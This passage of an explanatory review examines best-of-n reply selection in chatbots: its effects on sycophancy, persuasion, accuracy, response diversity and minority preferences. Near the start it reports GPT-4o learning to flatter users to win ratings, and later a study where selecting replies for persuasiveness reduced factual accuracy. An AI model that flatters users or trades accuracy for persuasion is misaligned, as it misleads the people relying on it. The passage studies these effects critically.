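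This failure came from training. OpenAI's account describes rewards that changed the model's weights and does not mention choosing among several replies to a live user. A system that selects replies with a reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings could develop the same fault, but the fault might be easier to undo, because the developer could replace the reward model without changing the chatbot.

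Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The user trial measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Ratings had also been used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval without being more helpful would still have passed.

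Chai's short trials have a milder form of this weakness, since a reward model that predicts longer conversations is bound to do well when judged on conversation length. The retention result is stronger evidence because none of the reward models had learned to predict whether people would come back weeks later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over such behaviour even if user trials look good.

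### Trials since 2025 with selection on and off

The next step would be to switch selection on for some users and off for others, then compare how often the two groups finish their tasks, how much they learn and how they feel. A brief search found no such trial from 2025 or 2026.

One live trial comes closer to measuring usefulness, but it tested a training method, not choosing among replies. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) compares a chatbot trained on several rewards with the existing one on the AI search service of RedNote, a Chinese social media app. Each chatbot served a fixed share of users. People spent time reading more of the new chatbot's answers and seemed to need fewer repeat searches. For a search service, these are better signs of usefulness than a long conversation.

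The closest test of selection measured persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid British adults to discuss political issues with chatbots meant to change their minds. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. The system chose each reply from at least 12 candidates in some conversations and used no selection in others.

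With open models from Meta's Llama family, selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, shifted opinions by about 9 points with selection and about 6 without it, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. With selection, the chatbots made about one more factual claim per conversation, and across the project, chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive.

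The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a chatbot to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The reward model had learned only to predict changes of opinion, and it seems to have reduced accuracy as a side effect of choosing replies packed with claims. A reward model trained to predict accuracy or learning might have the opposite effect, and the same experimental design could test this.

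Selection had much less effect on models that companies had already trained extensively, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In one study, choosing from 12 candidates made no measurable difference, and in another, choosing from 20 added 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

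## Measurements of response diversity

Selection can't reduce variety much in chatbots whose replies are already very alike, as those of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 may be. For other chatbots, whether selection narrows what people are told depends on the kind of variety. The few direct tests of best-of-n measured a kind that could stay high even if everyone who asked the same question got the same answer.

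### Four kinds of diversity

Researchers use the word "diversity" for four different things:

- **Variety within the candidate set** is how much the n replies to one message differ before the system chooses one.
- **Same-prompt diversity** is how much the displayed replies vary when people send the same message many times.
- **Across-prompt diversity** is how much the displayed replies vary from one message to another.
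- **Variety across users and viewpoints** is how well the replies serve people with different tastes, needs and opinions.

A chatbot's replies can have one kind of diversity and lack another. At temperature zero, everyone who sends the same message gets the same reply, but replies to a question about soup and a question about tax still use different words. If the scorer always ranks the same idea first, every user sees that idea, even when the candidate set contains ten different ones.

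Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured two kinds of diversity separately. They drew 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. For same-prompt diversity, they calculated how much the 16 replies to each prompt differed from one another and averaged the result over all the prompts. For across-prompt diversity, they took one reply to each prompt and calculated how much those 500 replies differed from one another.

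### Counting words, distances and ideas

The simplest measures count words. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Kirk's team counted distinct sequences of one to five words and corrected for this effect. Self-BLEU averages the overlap in word sequences between each reply and the others, so a lower value means more variety. All these measures count rewording as variety. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like a stream" share only the word "a", but they make the same comparison.

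Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. A text-embedding model turns each reply into a vector, or list of numbers. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. Two replies to the same message share a topic, a format and often a length, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that different ideas in answer to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, while replies to unrelated prompts typically scored 0.11.

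To count ideas directly, a person or a language model reads each reply and labels its main idea. A plain count gives too much weight to ideas that turn up only once, so Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of ideas:

e^(−Σ p_i · ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of replies with idea i. Three equally common ideas give 3. If one idea accounts for 90% of the replies and ten others for 1% each, the effective number is only 1.7. The result depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas (is a tide a kind of river?), and it doesn't show whether any of the ideas are good.

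Automatic labels also get less reliable as the text becomes more varied. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) compares two ways of grouping replies by meaning, one with a large language model and one with BERT, a much smaller model. The correlation between their results fell from 0.93 to 0.72 as the temperature used to generate the paraphrases rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Direct tests of best-of-n

Kirk's team compared three ways of getting a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts: training it on example summaries, adding reinforcement learning, and choosing the best of 16 summaries from the model trained on examples. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced same-prompt diversity in word sequences and embedding distance, but reduced across-prompt diversity much less. The best-of-16 summaries were at least as diverse across prompts as the unselected ones on both measures. The methods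 did not differ meaningfully in the number of contradictions between replies.

This limited evidence favors selection. GPT-4 also rated the selected summaries above those from reinforcement learning, so their variety didn't come with lower quality. But the main comparison of diversity among summaries generated from the same prompt covers only the model trained on examples and the one trained by reinforcement learning. Including best-of-16 would have required generating 128,000 candidates, compared with 8,000 summaries for an unselected model.

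It is also unclear how well the result carries over to chatbots. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity between the models, and they suspect their measures work only on short texts. When they raised the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, both same-prompt diversity and quality fell further. This fits the theoretical point that KL divergence can increase whether a model gains or loses variety.

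A second direct test comes from research on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise AI-written text. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) found that watermarks can make a model less safe or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Using a reward model to choose the best of two to four watermarked replies reversed most of these effects. The researchers then checked whether choosing from two replies reduced word variety across prompts. The table gives the type-token ratio, their measure of word variety, for two watermarking methods.

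| Model | Watermark | One reply | Best of two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gumbel | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | +3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KGW | 0.1025 | 0.1056 | +3.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Gumbel | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | −5.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | KGW | 0.1230 | 0.1184 | −3.7% |

Verma and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic loss, which is a fair reading of these four results, though both ratios for Phi-3-mini fell. The results are weak evidence that selection preserves variety, because a change of a few percent could come from differences in reply length alone, and the ratio could stay the same even if every user got an identical reply to each prompt. Every reply also carried a watermark, and the researchers think the watermark's randomness may have helped keep the vocabulary varied.

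A system that loses most of its variety with 16 candidates can also show little loss with two, even on a measure that counts ideas. Suppose a chatbot has ten equally good ideas for a message and uses each one 10% of the time, and the scorer always ranks them in the same order. The effective number of ideas falls from 10 to 8.3 with two candidates, to 5.3 with four and to 1.8 with 16.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure how the diversity of replies to the same prompt changes as n increases are hard to find. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) comes close, because it treats the answer chosen by best-of-n as random and estimates how often each possible answer would be chosen. One example uses a pool of 1,400 replies to a single mathematics question. The researchers expect the chosen answer to vary more when a question is hard for the chatbot and the reward model, but on questions with one right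 answer, that variation is mostly error.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training a model to prefer its own top-scoring replies raised its average reward but reduced the variety of its words. Choosing the top-scoring reply without training favours the same replies, so a similar loss of variety is plausible. The size of the loss could be quite different, though, because training also changes a model in other ways.

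### How alike replies are before selection

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. They drew 50 replies to each of 100 such messages from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same message was above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine words.

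These figures exaggerate the sameness of the replies, because even replies with different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7. Schaeffer's team found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, depending on how the ideas are separated. Jiang's team had reported 61% for all pairs, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs therefore exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the shared prompt can explain, a much smaller gap than the original comparison with unrelated prompts suggested. Jiang and colleagues now describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

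*Artificial Hivemind* gives the best-known example, reporting that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues partly confirmed this with 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models. They found a river in 80.5% of them, followed by many rarer images such as a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers, and they may not, since the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing but discarded them because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

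*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) includes a human baseline. Stories from a wide range of models resembled one another more than human-written stories on the same prompts did, and both later training and larger model size increased the similarity.

Some of the sameness comes from preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found little loss of diversity after training on examples but a large loss after direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. After that step, for 40–79% of the questions on a truthfulness test, all the answers had essentially the same meaning. Other repetition comes from the training examples. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. However,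 *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes models whose replies vary more than the texts they should imitate.

When chatbots are this repetitive, the choice of scorer greatly affects how varied the displayed replies are. If 80% of a chatbot's metaphors involve a river, a set of 16 candidates contains at least one without a river 97% of the time. A scorer that rewarded originality could therefore make the displayed replies more varied than the chatbot's typical output, while one that rewarded familiarity would remove the little variety there was.

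### What scorers do with equally good replies

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer replies to which a language model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would have this bias, and collecting more comparisons from the same kind of rater wouldn't remove it.

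Language models used as judges also prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it, according to a study by Wataoka and colleagues cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). Another study found that a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human prose. The main finding of *Is the Judge Its Twin?* is that training after the first stage makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge. Replacing a heavily trained judge with a less trained version of the same model may therefore do little to reduce the bias toward predictable text.

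Jiang's team tested how scorers handle replies that people like about equally. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared ten pairs of replies. The team compared these judgements with scores from six leading reward models and four language-model judges. The scores correlated clearly less with human ratings among replies of similar quality, and among replies on which people disagreed.

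Some of that drop is unavoidable, because even a good scorer's correlation falls when replies are nearly equal in quality and differ little in what it has to predict. An average of 25 ratings is also a noisier target when the raters disagree. The result still matters for selection, because the best candidates in a set are often close in quality.

When candidate replies are equally good, an individual user is no worse off whichever one is chosen, but making the same choice every time reduces variety without improving quality. A reward model always gives the same score to a given reply to a given message, so if it slightly overrates one style, replies in that style are chosen from every user's candidate set. Choosing at random among the equally good replies would preserve variety.

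### What a single score does to minority preferences

Suppose 70% of users prefer blunt advice and 30% prefer gentle advice, and the chatbot writes each kind half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on these users' choices would score blunt replies 0.85 points higher. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would treat a 99-to-1 split the same way. The table shows the share of users who get the kind of reply they prefer.

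| How the system chooses | Users who prefer blunt | Users who prefer gentle | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best of 4, one score for everyone | 94% | 6% | 68% |
| Soft best-of-n (λ = 1), many candidates | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Best of 4, scores fitted to each user | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Best-of-n with a single score raises the overall figure from 50% to 68%, but the minority gets what it wants much less often than with no selection. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this loss. Soft best-of-n protects the minority better but satisfies fewer people overall.

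Preference data often can't reveal such a split because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, existing datasets usually have only a few labels for each item, such as three. If 70% of people prefer one reply, three random labellers would still agree unanimously 37% of the time. With 25 judgements for each pair, Jiang and colleagues found frequent disagreement about replies to open-ended messages, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

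Not all of that disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people can rate routine exchanges without having a real preference. Raters may also agree on values but understand "helpful" or "harmless" differently. The paper recommends an "unsure" option, which would help separate indifference from a genuine minority view. Asking the same people again a week later would also help, since real preferences should last.

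Training can also narrow political and social viewpoints. *Diverse Preference Optimization* cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that models trained by reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty may express only a limited range of political views. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* examines populations that its researchers simulated by raising the temperature or by giving the model a description of a different person each time. Both results concern training, so they show what kind of loss to look for in a system that selects among replies, but they don't establish that the loss occurs there.

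### Making the candidates more varied

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied candidates, but it often lowers their quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a study in which higher temperatures were weakly linked to novelty and more strongly linked to incoherence. Raising the temperature may also add little variety. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, changing the sampling settings made little difference for preference-trained models.

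Changing the prompt works somewhat better. Schaeffer's team told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to think of the most likely metaphor and avoid it. The most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more replies couldn't be classified. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

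Verbalized sampling is a related method of requesting several replies at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one joke according to those probabilities. A system that selects replies by score could use the five jokes as its candidates. The method needs no training, but writing five jokes takes about five times as much text as writing one.

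Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, steer candidates apart while the model is writing them. The system writes several candidates in parallel. The first always takes the most probable token and sets a minimum quality for the rest. Each of the others starts in a different direction in the embedding space, and later the system pushes them away from one another. It favours continuations with a high value of

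Q · D / (Q + D)

where Q is the quality above the minimum and D is the diversity. The formula rewards balance: values of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09.

With 25 candidates, this increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer in the set by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the test. A perfect scorer could gain at most this much, and an imperfect one would gain less. Shi and colleagues also found that the model's own probabilities work well for rejecting very bad text but poorly as a target, since requiring very high probabilities excluded many correct answers.

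*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a way to increase variety without new training, by combining a pretrained model with its preference-trained version during text generation. Developers can also train for variety. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes a training method that produced more varied stories than the combined models did for most of the model families tested. For three models, the stories also got the highest score in their family from a reward model for writing quality. This suggests that variety can increase without reducing quality, though a reward model that gives higher scores to familiar writing may not measure quality reliably.

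### Choosing with variety in mind

Varied candidates reach users only if the system sometimes shows the less common ones. One option is to add a diversity term to the preference score:

score + β · (distance from replies already shown)

where β sets how much variety counts. The system would need a record of what it told other people who sent similar messages. Without a record, it could only measure distance from the other candidates, which would favour the oddest reply in the set, and that is often a broken one. The penalty that Ichihara's team tested has the opposite sign and removes unusual replies for this reason.

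A quality threshold reduces the risk. *Diverse Preference Optimization* trains a model on the most unusual reply among those whose reward exceeds a threshold. This raised the average reward and the variety of words. A live system could apply the same rule to its candidates, but it would be only as safe as the reward model that sets the threshold.

Choosing at random among the top replies needs no measure of diversity. In the example with ten equally good ideas, picking at random from the top four of 16 candidates gives an effective number of 3.8 ideas, compared with 1.8 when always picking the top one. If the scores instead reflect quality perfectly, the random choice lowers the gain in quality from 1.77 to 1.20 standard deviations, about the same as choosing the best of five. The rule does almost nothing for people whose preferred replies score badly, because replies scoring in the lower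 half would appear only 0.3% of the time.

A developer can limit the loss by choosing at random only among candidates within, say, 0.2 points of the top score. By the Bradley–Terry formula, at most 55% of people would then prefer the top reply to the one shown. If one candidate leads all the others by more than that margin, the system still picks it.

Showing several replies lets users decide for themselves, and it takes no extra generation because the candidates already exist. But the system has to pick replies that differ. In the blunt and gentle example, the top two of four candidates would both be blunt 69% of the time, although 88% of candidate sets contain both kinds. Users also have to read more, and the second reply is usually a little worse than the first. Few people would want to compare two answers to every message, so this suits requests for ideas or drafts better than quick questions.

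Scores fitted to each user do best in the table, but they need reliable data about each person, and a few noisy ratings may not be enough. Such scores could also increase flattery, because a score fitted to someone who likes agreement would rank agreeable replies higher.

### Picking the most typical reply on purpose

Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, take the opposite approach and look for the most typical candidate. Their method needs no reward model:

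1. Compare every pair of candidates by how many words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences they share.
2. Split the candidates into two groups where the similarities are weakest and keep the larger group. Repeat until no clean split remains.
3. Show the reply that is most similar to the rest of its group.

The method is based on the idea that good replies resemble one another, while mistakes tend to differ. The table compares it with a single reply and with best-of-16 using a reward model. The mathematics results are percentages of correct answers, and the summarization results measure word overlap with a reference summary.

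| Test | One reply | ModeX, 16 candidates | Reward model, 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 71.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 38.8 | 49.3 | 63.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen | 33.0 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Summaries, Llama | 34.0 | 35.8 | 35.7 |

Typicality is evidently a useful sign of quality for these tasks, though a reward model selects correct mathematics answers more often. Typical replies have an advantage in the summary test because common wording is more likely to match the reference. Choi and Li describe their method as suitable for open-ended text, but all their tasks have a correct answer or a reference to match.

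For requests without a single correct answer, choosing from the largest group of similar replies would remove variety by design. If 80% of a chatbot's metaphors about time involve a river and replies are grouped by idea, river metaphors would form the majority in more than 99% of sets of 16 replies, so nearly every user would get one. Choosing by reward model would have this effect only if the model scored river metaphors higher.

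### Does a user who sees one answer lose anything?

Supporters of selection can argue that a loss of diversity doesn't matter to the individual user, who sees one answer, never learns what other people got, and is better off if that answer is better. Whether they are right depends on what the user wants from the chatbot.

This argument is least convincing for brainstorming, which accounted for 15% of the open-ended messages in Jiang's collection. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) cites experiments in which AI help made individual stories seem more creative but made the group's stories less varied overall. The experiments compared writing with and without AI, so they can't show how much selection would add to the loss of variety.

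Selection can also hurt individual users who ask for a different reply, as Chai's users often did. In the example with ten equally good ideas, a second request returns the same idea 10% of the time without selection and 69% of the time with the best of 16. Someone who asks for ten ideas in one reply is less affected, because a scorer that gives good lists high scores may well favor a varied one.

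The loss is harder to notice with advice, because a person who would have preferred the gentle reply doesn't know that the chatbot could have written it. Sameness also weakens second opinions. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job and a friend asks it the same question, matching answers may feel like confirmation even though the same scorer selected both. When one course of action is clearly safer, though, everyone benefits from a scorer that reliably picks it.

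Diversity has little value in answers to factual questions. Giving some users the wrong capital of France doesn't help them, and answers that all mean the same thing are a problem only if they are wrong. But differences between answers can reveal that a chatbot is guessing, and selection hides them by showing a single confident reply. The system has already generated the other candidates, so before discarding them it could check how much they disagree and warn the user if they differ widely.
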